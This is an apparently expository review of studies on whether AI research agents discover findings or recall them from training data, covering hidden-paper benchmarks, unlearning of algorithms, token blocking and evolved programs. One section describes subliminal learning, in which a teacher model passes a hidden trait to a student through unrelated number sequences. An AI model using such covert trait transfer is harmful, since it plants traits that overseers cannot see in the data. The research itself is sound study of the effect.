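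| Paper | Public by | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (ICLR 2025) | Autumn 2024 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Low-rank structure (ICLR 2026) | Autumn 2025 | Only through later training | Possible | Possible |
| Memory (ICLR 2026) | Autumn 2025 | Only through later training | Possible | Possible |
| Subliminal learning | June 2026 | No | No | No |
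| Visual hallucination | June 2026 | No | No | No |

So at least two of the three models could have trained on each hidden paper. Preprints may have appeared even earlier than the submissions.

Du and Chung acknowledge that they can't rule out exposure. They mention that "direct prompting" failed to recover most of the findings, but they don't give the prompts or the scores. They also don't report whether the models recognised the papers' titles or could describe their contents. Their main argument against recall is that the other systems, built on the same models, recovered little.

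### Does recall explain the scores?

That argument is somewhat persuasive. Du and Chung found that the other systems often chose unsuitable probe targets early in the planning task, which spoiled the later analyses. A model that readily recalled the paper would have chosen suitable ones.

Station also had three models to draw on, while each of the other systems had one. But combining the models' knowledge isn't enough to explain the gap. Even if the findings in one report from each of the four comparison systems overlapped as little as possible, the four reports together would contain on average at most 39% of the planning findings, 47% of the low-rank findings and 18% of the memory findings, far less than Station recovered on each task.

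AI Scientist-v2 recovered an average of 21.8% of the findings in the two ICLR 2026 papers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 18.5% with GPT-5.5 and 16.2% with Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the model least likely to have seen the papers. Three runs per task are too few to rank the models, but there is no sign that a later cutoff helped.

Station's agents missed some of the papers' more distinctive findings, which someone who remembered the papers would probably remember. They didn't discover that the puzzle-solving network plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In the low-rank task, they recovered only 18.5% of the findings about using some contexts to predict the output for another. The agents may have remembered these findings but been unable to produce the evidence needed for a point. Du and Chung have published the agents' full dialogues, so other researchers could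 search for findings that the agents mentioned but never confirmed.

However, a model may recall something in one setting but not in another, and hints made a large difference in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Station's agents give each other many hints in papers, forum posts and reviews. One Meta Reflection prompt tells GPT-5.5 to "recall a human researcher solving a problem similar to the research task" and explain how that person approached it. If GPT-5.5 had read the hidden paper, this prompt would be close to a request for that paper's method.

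The length of a run seems to have made little difference, although a longer run gives agents more chances to recall something from memory. Station had already recovered 61.2% of the findings after 100 rounds, when its agents had written 2.5 to 4 million tokens per run. AI Scientist-v2 wrote between 5 and 61 million tokens per run and recovered far less. The material the agents read and responded to probably mattered more than how much they wrote.

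Du and Chung also ran the planning task without the Supervisor and Meta Reflection. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still three times the best result of any other system on that task. The average time an agent spent on one research direction fell from 67.0 to 55.5 rounds, which fits their explanation that the two mechanisms made agents more persistent. But removing Meta Reflection also removed GPT-5.5's advice to the Gemini and Claude agents. GPT-5.5's training data may cover the planning paper better than Gemini's, because the paper had been public for more than a year at GPT-5.5's cutoff but only a few months at Gemini's. Because Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, the drop could come from less persistence, worse advice or less recall of the paper.

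One of their examples shows how hard these are to separate. An agent had been studying how the network represents walls and corridors, which don't move. During Meta Reflection, GPT-5.5 pointed out that this had little to do with planning, and the agent applied the same analysis to the boxes. That brought the agent closer to the published work, but anyone who understood the puzzle could have given the same advice.

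### GPT-5.5 as writer and grader

GPT-5.5 both wrote and graded Station's final reports. A model may grade its own writing more highly, but this can't explain Station's lead, because GPT-5.5 also wrote the reports for the two systems with the lowest averages, Codex Multiagent-v2 and one version of AI Scientist-v2.

Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to grade six reports without knowing which system produced each one. The author agreed with the majority of GPT-5.5's three grades on 64 of 66 judgments (97%). Many of these judgments were probably easy, because four of the six reports came from the comparison systems, which recovered very little. At the average recovery rates, a grader who always answered "no" would agree on about two-thirds of the judgments. The agreement is still good, but it covers only one of the three tasks. Chung is also a co-author of the planning paper,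 and he and Du don't name the author who graded the reports.

Writing the report may be a bigger problem than the grading. The model that writes it has to choose the most important results from hundreds of rounds of work, and if it knows the published paper, it may choose those that resemble the paper's. Du and Chung could test this by having Gemini write the reports for the two ICLR 2026 tasks. An even better test would use Gemini for every role in Station, including reviewing and coding.

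On balance, I would not expect simple recall of the papers to produce this pattern of scores.

 Partial recall is harder to exclude, because a vague memory of which concept to probe could save an agent many failed experiments.

### A match on subliminal learning

Du and Chung also gave Station two questions without a hidden paper and ran each once. They then compared the agents' findings with recent work and reported two matches with papers from June 2026. The system cards for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 date from April 2026, and Gemini's cutoff is more than a year earlier. Unless the results circulated long before the papers, the models can't have learned them in training.

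The first question concerned subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to that trait. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

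The fine-tuning in these experiments usually relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, so it limits how many independent directions the change can have. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. A higher rank gives the student more capacity to learn, so one might expect it to pick up the trait more easily.

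Station's agents found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks and hardly at all at very low or high ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same inverted-U curve. The agents also found that a few leading directions of the change in the early layers carried most of the trait. Nief and colleagues similarly traced the effect to early layers, and found that at ranks below 64 the leading direction alone recovered most of it.

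Much of the groundwork was public before the cutoffs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GreaterWrong's index of forum posts on *subliminal learning* dates the original announcement to July 2025 and a proposed explanation to August. According to Nief and colleagues, the original study used LoRA at rank 8. Du and Chung gave all the agents a summary of earlier work, a working LoRA setup and some suggested directions, including tests of sensitivity to hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). Rank is one of the main hyperparameters of LoRA, so varying it was an obvious experiment. Du and Chung don't say when they wrote these suggestions or ran the agents, so it is unclear whether they already knew of the June paper.

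They selected the matches after the runs by looking for interesting findings and comparing them with related work. They don't report how many findings they considered, and a larger number would make a chance match more likely. The agreement with Nief and colleagues on three related points makes pure luck less likely, though a group that studies rank will naturally look at the leading directions next.

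### Agreement on an artefact

*Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* (Feng, July 2026) showed that the inverted U depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank and followed the common convention of setting $\alpha = r$, under which low ranks need a higher learning rate. At the shared rate, the low-rank students barely learned the trait. When Feng chose the best learning rate for each rank, the low ranks transferred the trait most strongly and the inverted U disappeared.

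The failure at high ranks came from the small amount of data, whereas the failure at low ranks came from the learning rate. With 10,000 training examples, Feng found no learning rate at which rank 256 worked. But with 500,000 examples, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the trait transferred strongly at every rank they tested, and also when they trained all the weights without LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) likewise found little decline up to rank 256 in students trained on 100,000 sequences, though with a different model and measure.

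The agents and the human researchers ran much the same experiment, so they could easily share a mistake, and their agreement adds less credibility than agreement between independent experiments usually would. It shows that the curve appears under certain settings, but not that it is a general property of subliminal learning. Du and Chung cite Feng's objection in an appendix, but their main text still presents the curve as a discovery. One of the Meta Reflection prompts even includes the question of whether the agent tuned its hyperparameters before drawing a conclusion.

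The match is still good evidence against recall, given the dates. But anyone who varies the rank under similar settings is likely to get the same curve, as with Zeytuncu's cubic. The match shows that agents can choose a sensible experiment and interpret the result, which requires less originality than "discovery" suggests.

The agents also made a finding that Du and Chung believe is new. At rank 128, training all 28 layers left the student's preference for cats at 4.4%, slightly below the original model's 5.7%. Training only the first 14 layers raised it to 30.2%. Du and Chung repeated the comparison with four other animals and found an increase each time. They suggest that training the later layers can interfere with the transfer.

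Another possible explanation is that training half the layers helps because it restricts the student's training, whichever half is chosen. Feng and colleagues found that various restrictions, such as penalising large changes to the weights, strengthened the transfer when data were scarce. To separate the two explanations, Du and Chung would need to train only the last 14 layers, a comparison they don't report.

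### A match on visual hallucination

The other question concerned vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there. Du and Chung asked the agents to find the parts of a model that contribute to such errors and modify those parts to reduce the errors. In InternVL3.5-8B, the agents halved the output of the feed-forward blocks in the last two layers while the model processed the prompt. These blocks process each position in the text separately. Correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40.

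When Du and Chung tested the change on 1,000 other questions, the same model improved only from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models gained 1.2, 3.7 and 12.7 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B gained the most, but it had started at 58.5%, about 31 points below the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. That low score may reflect a problem specific to that model or test, such as the format of its answers, rather than its visual perception.

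*FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also weakens feed-forward outputs, and gives the same explanation as the agents for why this helps, which is that these blocks add language priors (expectations based on text alone) that can override the visual input. But the two methods act on different layers. *FADE* identifies layers 16–22 of LLaVA-1.5-7B as critical and reports its best results on yes-or-no questions at layer 18, while the agents changed the last two layers of their model. The methods match if both are described as weakening feed-forward blocks to reduce language priors, but not if the choice of layer is part of the method.

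The main ingredients were also public well before June 2026. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes hallucination to language priors, and a 2021 paper that describes feed-forward blocks as stores of knowledge. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) found that three models had mostly finished integrating visual information by about layer 25. That makes the last layers a reasonable place to look for the influence of language. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could have seen all of this in training. An agent that knew it and had to modify a component would need little invention to try turning down the late feed-forward blocks.

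Several groups were trying related methods within weeks of each other. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which appeared a month before Guo and colleagues' paper, reduced hallucination by scaling down the outputs of selected components, while scaling down random components produced no systematic reduction. An agent that had read the same earlier literature therefore had a fair chance of matching at least one of their methods.

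## Foundational algorithms after unlearning

Du and Chung had to argue from dates because their agents' models kept everything they had learned in training. Unlearning instead tries to remove specific knowledge from the model. Yang proposes a test in which a model has to derive a result after unlearning it. He calls this an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one part of a system to find out what the rest can do without it. The derivation would have to pass an external check, such as a proof assistant (a program that verifies every step of a proof) or a hidden set of test cases. Yang also wants audits of the removal, including indirect questions about the result, probes of the model's internal activity, and attempts to restore the knowledge with a little more training.

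Yang's paper contains no experiments. It argues that success would be evidence that a model can construct knowledge, and that failure would reveal a limit. The argument about failure is weaker, since a model can also fail because unlearning damaged it.

Zhao and colleagues developed the same idea independently and tested it. The first version of their paper, from April 2026, covered 10 well-known algorithms. The October 2026 revision covers 20 and replaces one of the three models.

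### Training a model to forget an algorithm

The revised study uses Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-4-12B, which are open models with about 4, 4 and 12 billion weights. The first and the last write out long reasoning before they answer. Zhao and colleagues made a separate unlearned copy for each combination of model and algorithm, by training the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

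The forget loss falls as the model reveals less about the algorithm, and the retain loss falls as it stays closer to its old behaviour on other subjects. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two. A large $\lambda$ protects the model's other abilities but may leave more of the algorithm in the model. The reported settings use $\lambda = 1$.

The forget loss comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each question about the algorithm, and an LLM judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. An answer earns 1 only if it is readable and reveals no knowledge of the algorithm. Without the readability condition, the model could earn the reward by writing gibberish. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average of the 16.

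Each algorithm has 40–60 of these questions. Some name the algorithm and ask what it does, while others describe a problem and ask how to solve it.

At first, nearly every answer reveals the algorithm, so all 16 score 0 and the training has nothing to reinforce. Zhao and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 examples in which it doesn't know the algorithm. To get examples in the model's own style, they replaced the algorithm's name with a random string, collected the model's answers about it, and then put the real name back. They also began each answer to the forget questions with "Okay, I remember it", so that the model couldn't get the reward just by learning to open with a refusal.

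For the retain loss, the model trained on about 20,000 general questions, with its own original answers as the target.

### The recovery task

The unlearned model then receives a programming problem that the missing algorithm solves. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the problem is to find the shortest routes from one point in a network to every other point. The prompt asks the model to derive a "brand-new approach" instead of adapting existing algorithms, and states how fast the program must be.

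The model can run code in a Python interpreter before it submits a program. If the program fails, the model can try again, for up to 20 rounds. Between rounds, a verifier that has been told not to mention the correct solution explains why the last program failed. In the standard setting, the verifier is the same model.

Zhao and colleagues set the time limit by running a reference program for each algorithm on the test cases, taking the longest average time and adding 0.1 seconds. They also checked accepted programs by hand. For example, they didn't count one of Gemma's programs for finding the value that fills more than half of a list. The program looked at 64 fixed positions and counted how often each value it found there occurred in the list. It passed the tests, but it would fail if the majority value were at none of those positions.

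The model receives no hint, a general strategy (level 1) or step-by-step instructions (level 2). At each of these three hint levels, it makes 128 attempts, spread over eight versions of the problem.

Even the prompt without hints contains information about the method, because the required speed narrows the possibilities. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two matrices, which are tables of numbers, by splitting each into four blocks. The ordinary way of combining the blocks takes eight smaller multiplications, and the total work grows as $n^3$ for matrices with $n$ rows. Strassen's algorithm takes seven, so the work grows as $n^{\log_2 7}$, or about $n^{2.81}$. The prompt asks for exactly $n^{\log_2 7}$, so a model that understands how such formulas arise can infer that it needs seven multiplications of half-size blocks, though it still has to work out which seven.

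### How often the models recovered the algorithms

Without hints, none of the three models ever recovered nine of the 20 algorithms. The table shows average recovery rates without hints.

| | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80.7% | 38.0% | 80.3% |
| After unlearning | 30.1% | 6.6% | 35.2% |
| After as a share of before | 37% | 17% | 44% |

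If an unlearned model behaved exactly like one that had never seen the algorithm, the last row would estimate the share of matches that did not depend on exposure.

Results varied widely between algorithms, which the averages don't show. Both thinking models recovered Kadane's algorithm and Huffman coding almost every time. Kadane's algorithm finds the run of neighbouring numbers in a list with the largest sum. It reads the list once and, at each number, either extends the current run or starts a new one, whichever gives the larger sum. Huffman coding gives short codes to common symbols by repeatedly merging the two rarest. No model recovered Strassen's algorithm or the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost.

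Zhao and colleagues observe that the models tended to recover algorithms with a simple structure or core idea. How hard an algorithm is to program doesn't reliably predict whether a model will recover it. The programming site Luogu rates standard problems for Moore voting and Kadane's algorithm at level 2 of 8, yet Qwen3-4B-Thinking never recovered Moore voting without hints. Moore voting finds a majority value while storing only one candidate and a counter. The counter goes up when the next value matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. If the counter is at zero, the next value becomes the candidate. This takes only a few lines of code, but it isn't obvious that a majority value must end up as the candidate.

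Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the same calculation as for the ten recognised papers. Zhao and colleagues also trained only one unlearned copy for each combination of model and algorithm, so their results don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

Some of the zero recovery rates don't show an effect of unlearning. Before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking also failed all 128 attempts at Strassen's algorithm without hints, although many textbooks describe it. Gemma's failure is more informative because it had succeeded in 60.9% of attempts before unlearning. The original Qwen3-4B-Instruct recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in only 2.3% of attempts without hints but in 89.8% with a general hint, so it almost certainly knew the algorithm. Perhaps it took the request for a brand-new approach literally. A low recovery rate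 can therefore have causes other than missing knowledge.

### Two attempts at Dijkstra's algorithm

Dijkstra's algorithm gives the starting point a distance of 0 and every other point a distance of infinity. It then repeatedly picks the unfinished point with the smallest distance, marks it as finished, and checks whether going through it shortens the route to any of its neighbours. If no link has a negative length, a later detour can't shorten the route to a finished point. With $N$ points and $M$ links, scanning for the nearest point takes about $N^2$ steps and checking the links takes $M$. The slower Bellman–Ford algorithm checks every link up to $N-1$ times, which takes about $N \times M$ steps. In a network of 1,000 points with nearly a million links, Bellman–Ford takes about a billion steps and Dijkstra's algorithm takes about two million.

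Zhao and colleagues published abridged transcripts of a successful and a failed attempt by Qwen3-4B-Thinking after it had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm. Both attempts were without hints. The successful one took four rounds:

1. The model considered Bellman–Ford and another known algorithm, Floyd–Warshall, and noted that both were too slow. It wrote that it was giving up, and tried a program that treated every link as having length 1.
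2. It recognised that this was wrong for a network with different lengths, but the program it submitted still made the same assumption. The verifier pointed this out.
3. It submitted Bellman–Ford, which ran out of time. The verifier explained that the work grew as $N \times M$.
4. It realised that it could reach the required speed by scanning all the unprocessed points after each step to find the one with the smallest distance. It submitted this program, which passed.

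The model seems to have used the required speed to find the solution, since it presented the scan as a way to reach $N^2 + M$. It also described the scan as an alternative to a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest item. Textbooks often present Dijkstra's algorithm with a heap, so this remark may come from knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. But heaps are also common in other algorithms, and anyone looking for the smallest item in a list might think of one.

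In the failed attempt, the model submitted Bellman–Ford in the first, tenth and twentieth rounds, although the verifier repeatedly reported that it was too slow. In the tenth round, the model considered using a priority queue to process the points in order of their current distance. This is the central idea of Dijkstra's algorithm, but the model dismissed it because "that's for Prim's algorithm". By the last round, it suspected that the required speed was a mistake.

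Prim's algorithm connects all the points of a network with the smallest total length of links. Like Dijkstra's, it adds one point at a time, but it picks the point with the shortest link to those already connected, whereas Dijkstra's picks the point nearest to the start. To recover Dijkstra's algorithm, a model that still knows Prim's therefore needs to change little more than which distances it compares. Yang's forget-closure might have to include Prim's algorithm, but Zhao and colleagues unlearned only one algorithm at a time. Similarly, merging the two smallest items is a familiar step in other problems, such as combining sorted files efficiently, which may have helped the models recover Huffman coding.

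### Thought collapse

When Zhao and colleagues removed the verifier, the models' answers became shorter from round to round and contained fewer new ideas. Some models stopped working on the problem or blamed the test. The researchers call this thought collapse. One model that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm decided by the tenth round that the stated speed was wrong, and in the twentieth it submitted Bellman–Ford "one last time". In the third round, it too had considered picking the next point by smallest distance but dismissed the idea as Prim's algorithm.

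In the first version of the paper, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered an average of 9.5% across the ten algorithms without a verifier, 21.8% when it verified its own programs, and 34.8% when the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 verified them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had not unlearned anything, so its explanations could have pointed Qwen towards the hidden algorithm even though it was instructed not to give the solution.

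The verifier mainly helped with algorithms that the model could already recover. Even with DeepSeek-V3.2's feedback, Qwen3-4B-Thinking never recovered Moore voting, Strassen's algorithm, Knuth–Morris–Pratt or Manacher's algorithm, which finds the longest palindrome in a text. In the revised study, every algorithm that this model recovered within 128 attempts appeared in the first round of at least one attempt, so later rounds made success more frequent but added no new algorithms. Zhao and colleagues suggest that success depends heavily on the first direction the model tries. If so, a model like this would gain more from starting over than from continuing to revise a poor idea.

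### Blocking the name

Zhao and colleagues did not use unlearning in the experiment that blocked the algorithms' names. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to come next. The researchers set the scores of certain tokens to minus infinity so that the model could never choose them.

Blocking the name "Dijkstra" took several rounds. With the usual spelling blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote "Dijsktra", and with that blocked too, it wrote "DJikstra". An LLM searched the model's answers for names, and people reviewed the tokens before blocking them. The final list for Dijkstra's algorithm contained 42 tokens, including the beginnings of other algorithms' names, such as Prim and Bellman–Ford, and a few single capital letters.

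The recovery rate fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points across four models. The table shows the rates without hints for two of them, before and after the researchers blocked the names.

| | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean algorithm (greatest common divisor) | 100% → 100% | 98.4% → 96.9% |
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 100% → 93.0% | 52.3% → 49.2% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (finding a word in a text) | 100% → 99.2% | 89.1% → 53.1% |
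| Manacher (longest palindrome) | 94.5% → 18.0% | 94.5% → 29.7% |
| Stoer–Wagner (cheapest way to split a network) | 69.5% → 0% | 93.0% → 0% |
| Pollard's rho (factors of a large number) | 75.0% → 0% | 88.3% → 0% |
| Average over 20 algorithms | 80.7% → 57.9% | 80.3% → 48.9% |

When Qwen3-4B-Thinking was blocked from writing the algorithm's name, it still described picking the nearest point and updating its neighbours, and it wrote a correct version of Dijkstra's algorithm. For the Stoer–Wagner problem, it submitted a program that considered only cuts separating a single point from the rest, so it missed any lower-weight split between two larger groups. It had used the right algorithm immediately when it could write the name.

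Blocking tokens can also impair a model's general reasoning. Zhao and colleagues checked this with AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score fell from 81.3 to 72.4 and Gemma-4-12B's from 82.2 to 67.4, so general damage may explain part of their lower recovery. The two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, are better evidence because their AIME25 scores fell by only 0.2 points each and their scores on a programming benchmark by 3 to 5 points, while their recovery rates fell by 17.9 and 20.8 points. With the names blocked, Gemma-4-31B recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in only 28.1% of attempts. Before blocking, it averaged 98.6% over all 20 algorithms, so its rate for Dijkstra's algorithm must have been at least 72%.

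The name can work as a retrieval cue because a model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output, so writing "Stoer–Wagner" makes the steps of that algorithm more likely to follow. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in unlearned models. Once a model happened to produce the first token of an answer it had been trained to forget, it produced the rest with high confidence. For very famous algorithms, the models can probably recall the method in so many other ways that losing the name hardly matters. GPT-5 may also have relied on the name in the runs where it wrote "CWoLa", but nobody has tested this. The effect may not come only from the target's own name, because the researchers also blocked the names of related algorithms that the model could have built on.

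A model that fails after unlearning may still have the algorithm in its weights. Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed every attempt at Stoer–Wagner and Pollard's rho with its weights unchanged, so it can have an algorithm in its weights and never use it in 128 attempts. Unlearning might produce the same result by weakening the link between a problem and the algorithm's name without removing the algorithm itself.

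### Does recovery after unlearning set an upper bound?

Zhao and colleagues treat an unlearned model's recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on how often it could reinvent the algorithm. They reason that unlearning may leave some knowledge behind, and that this can only help. But unlearning can also damage abilities that the model needs, so the recovery rate $R$ contains errors in both directions:

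$$R_{\text{unlearned}} = R_{\text{never seen}} + \text{gain from leftover knowledge} - \text{loss from damage}.$$

The rate is an upper bound only if the gain is at least as large as the loss.

Leftover knowledge is common after unlearning. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 public models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. They asked questions that implied an author without giving the name, and kept the cases in which the model didn't answer with it. They then translated the activity in the model's middle layers into words and checked whether any part of the name was among the top ten. If $A$ is the share of questions for which it was, the score is

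$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{never trained}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{never trained}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the name is no more accessible than in a model that never trained on these authors, and 1 means it is as accessible as before unlearning. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above 0. The result depended strongly on the unlearning method, with medians ranging from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues didn't test the method that Zhao and colleagues used. A biography of an invented author is also a much more isolated piece of knowledge than an algorithm.

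Unlearned knowledge can also return. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with several common unlearning methods quickly regained the forgotten answers when fine-tuned on them. Those models could simply have learned the answers again from the new training data. In a stronger test, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on questions with the same format as the forgotten ones but about different people or things, and the forgotten answers came back. The new text did not contain those answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

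Repeated sampling can bring out leftover knowledge without any training. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested models that had unlearned a news story about a Polish bus route whose number changed from 666 to 669. When the models always chose the most probable token, they gave nonsense or unrelated text. When the researchers drew 64 random answers from each model, at least one contained 669. But one of the 64 answers from a model retrained without the story also contained 669, and that model could have guessed a number close to the 666 in the question. A single correct answer among many samples is therefore weak evidence of memory when the answer is easy to guess.

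If leftover knowledge produces the right answer in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{128}$, or about 72%. Zhao and colleagues' design therefore gave leftover knowledge many chances to appear, and for nine algorithms it never did in 384 attempts without hints. But a few successes in 128 attempts may come from memory that a single test would have missed.

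They checked the unlearning mainly by asking each model about 50 questions on the algorithm and having an LLM judge whether the model had forgotten it. In the first version of the paper, Qwen3-4B-Thinking passed 99.8% of these checks on average. In the revised version, the judge is also told to count an answer as forgotten if there isn't enough information to decide. The check also resembles the reward used in training, so a high score partly shows that the training achieved its target. Song and colleagues demonstrated the danger of training on a check. When they trained models to lower their score on the audit of the middle layers, the score fell, but the models recovered more of the forgotten knowledge after fine-tuning.

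The first version of the paper included a stronger check, in which Zhao and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B-Thinking after unlearning. Earlier research had found that this further training step makes unlearning harder to reverse. The model recovered the same five of ten algorithms as before, at an average rate of about 21% both times. If leftover knowledge explained most of the successes, and distillation had removed much of it, the average should have fallen.

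Damage is easiest to see in Gemma-4-12B. After it unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which restores a text whose letters a compression program has rearranged, its AIME25 score fell from 82.2 to 45.6. A failure to reinvent the algorithm after that much damage is weak evidence about what an undamaged model could do. Gemma had also recovered the algorithm in only 21.1% of attempts before unlearning. Qwen3-4B-Thinking is a much better test. It recovered the algorithm in 76.6% of attempts before unlearning and failed afterward, although its AIME25 score fell only from 81.3 to 78.9. General damage to its reasoning probably doesn't explain the failure, but it may have lost narrower knowledge about handling text that reinvention would need and AIME25 wouldn't test.

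*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found both problems in a single reasoning model. After unlearning, the model's final answers suggested that it had forgotten the hazardous knowledge, but its written reasoning still contained sensitive details. The model also did worse on tests of mathematics and science. Zhao and colleagues partly avoid the first problem because their judge reads the reasoning as well as the answer.

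But the reward may have made reinvention less likely. Under the judge's instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm, an answer that correctly states the core mechanism gets no reward, even if it doesn't name the algorithm or presents the mechanism as a fresh derivation. The training therefore discouraged deriving the algorithm as well as remembering it. This could explain why two attempts reached the idea of processing points by distance and then attributed it to Prim's algorithm. A model that had never seen Dijkstra's algorithm would not have had this training and might have developed the idea further.

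The recovery rate is therefore better treated as a rough estimate, which could be too high or too low, than as an upper bound. The upper-bound claim is least secure for the algorithms with a recovery rate of zero, because even slight damage or learned avoidance could have prevented a rare success. Training a model without the knowledge from the start would avoid these problems, but it would take far more compute than unlearning.

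### What success with hints adds

The hints help show what the unlearned models had lost. Unlearning lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average recovery rate by about 51 percentage points without hints, but by only about 7 points, from 79.3%, with step-by-step instructions. So the unlearned model could still understand most of the algorithms and program them fast enough. It recovered Moore voting every time with these instructions, so poor programming can't explain its failure without hints.

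But success at level 2 isn't reinvention. The hint for Strassen's algorithm lists all seven multiplications and how to combine them, so the model only has to turn them into an efficient program. In the first version of the paper, Qwen3-4B-Thinking managed this only after extra training on the task itself, with a larger reward for faster programs.

Even the general hints can reveal the main idea. The hint for Dijkstra's algorithm is to select the unvisited point that seems closest to the start and use it to update the distances to its neighbours, which is almost the whole algorithm. The hint for Strassen's algorithm is to split the matrices into quarters and use fewer than eight multiplications, which the required speed already implies. Comparing two algorithms at the same hint level therefore doesn't show which is easier to reinvent.

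A hint can also prompt the model to recall knowledge that unlearning suppressed but didn't remove. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM coach guided unlearned models through several rounds of dialogue. Their accuracy rose steadily, but they didn't recover all of the lost knowledge. The coach may have reminded the models of suppressed knowledge or taught them the answers. The same ambiguity applies to the hints for algorithms. Giving the same hints to a small model that had never trained on the algorithm could reduce it.

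Detailed hints sometimes lowered the success rates of models that hadn't unlearned anything. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate for the Hungarian algorithm fell from 44.5% without hints to 1.6% with step-by-step instructions. Zhao and colleagues think the model normally recalls the algorithm, but when given instructions, it follows them and then misreads a step or writes a program that is too slow. If so, the original models' high scores without hints came largely from recall, as expected for textbook algorithms.

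### The size of the models

Zhao and colleagues conclude that current LLM systems have limited ability to make foundational innovations in algorithms. Their unlearning experiments support this only for models with 4 to 12 billion weights, which are much weaker than the best systems of 2026. The two Qwen models are the same size, yet the thinking version recovered 30.1% after unlearning and the other version recovered 6.6%, so how a model has learned to reason also matters a great deal.

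In the experiments with blocked names, larger models did better on some of the hardest cases. For the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, the success rates of both smaller models fell to zero, while Qwen3.8-27B still succeeded in 31.2% of attempts and Gemma-4-31B in 68.8%. The larger models may have derived the algorithm, or remembered it well enough not to need its name. Making models of that size unlearn the algorithm could help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders can't do this with closed models such as GPT-5.5 because they don't have the weights.

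## Systems that never saw the method

Zhao and colleagues couldn't be sure that unlearning had fully removed an algorithm, or that it had left the model's other abilities intact. A system that never learned the algorithm avoids both problems. Researchers have built such systems by evolving programs without any text, and by training language models only on text from before a chosen date.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from empty programs

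Real, Liang and colleagues (*AutoML-Zero*, 2020) built a search system that rediscovered how to train a small neural network. It began with empty programs and changed them at random, so it had nothing to recall.

Each program has three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an example's features into a prediction, and Learn can change the memory after seeing the correct label. To score a program, the system runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on new examples to measure the error. The full instruction list has 65 operations, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector. It is limited to operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and it excludes derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

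The system runs many parallel processes, each usually keeping 100 to 1,000 programs. In every cycle it deletes the oldest program, picks ten at random, copies the best of them and usually makes one random change to the copy. The change can add or remove an instruction, fill one of the three parts with random instructions, or alter an instruction's inputs, output or constants.

The experiments moved from easy targets to harder ones. The first used data that a linear formula could fit, and its benchmark was a linear model trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce its error. Only about one random program in ten million beat this benchmark, and evolution was about five times as efficient as random search at finding one.

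Next, Real and colleagues labelled the data with two-layer neural networks that had random weights. When they scored programs on a single network, evolution produced a program with that network's weights written into it. Fixed weights no longer worked when they scored programs on many networks, such as 100, and evolution then produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight by passing the error back through the layers.

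The evolved program differs slightly from textbook backpropagation. It calculates the first layer's update correctly, but its second-layer update depends only on whether each unit responded, when it should depend on how strongly. A system that had copied the textbook method would probably not have made this change.

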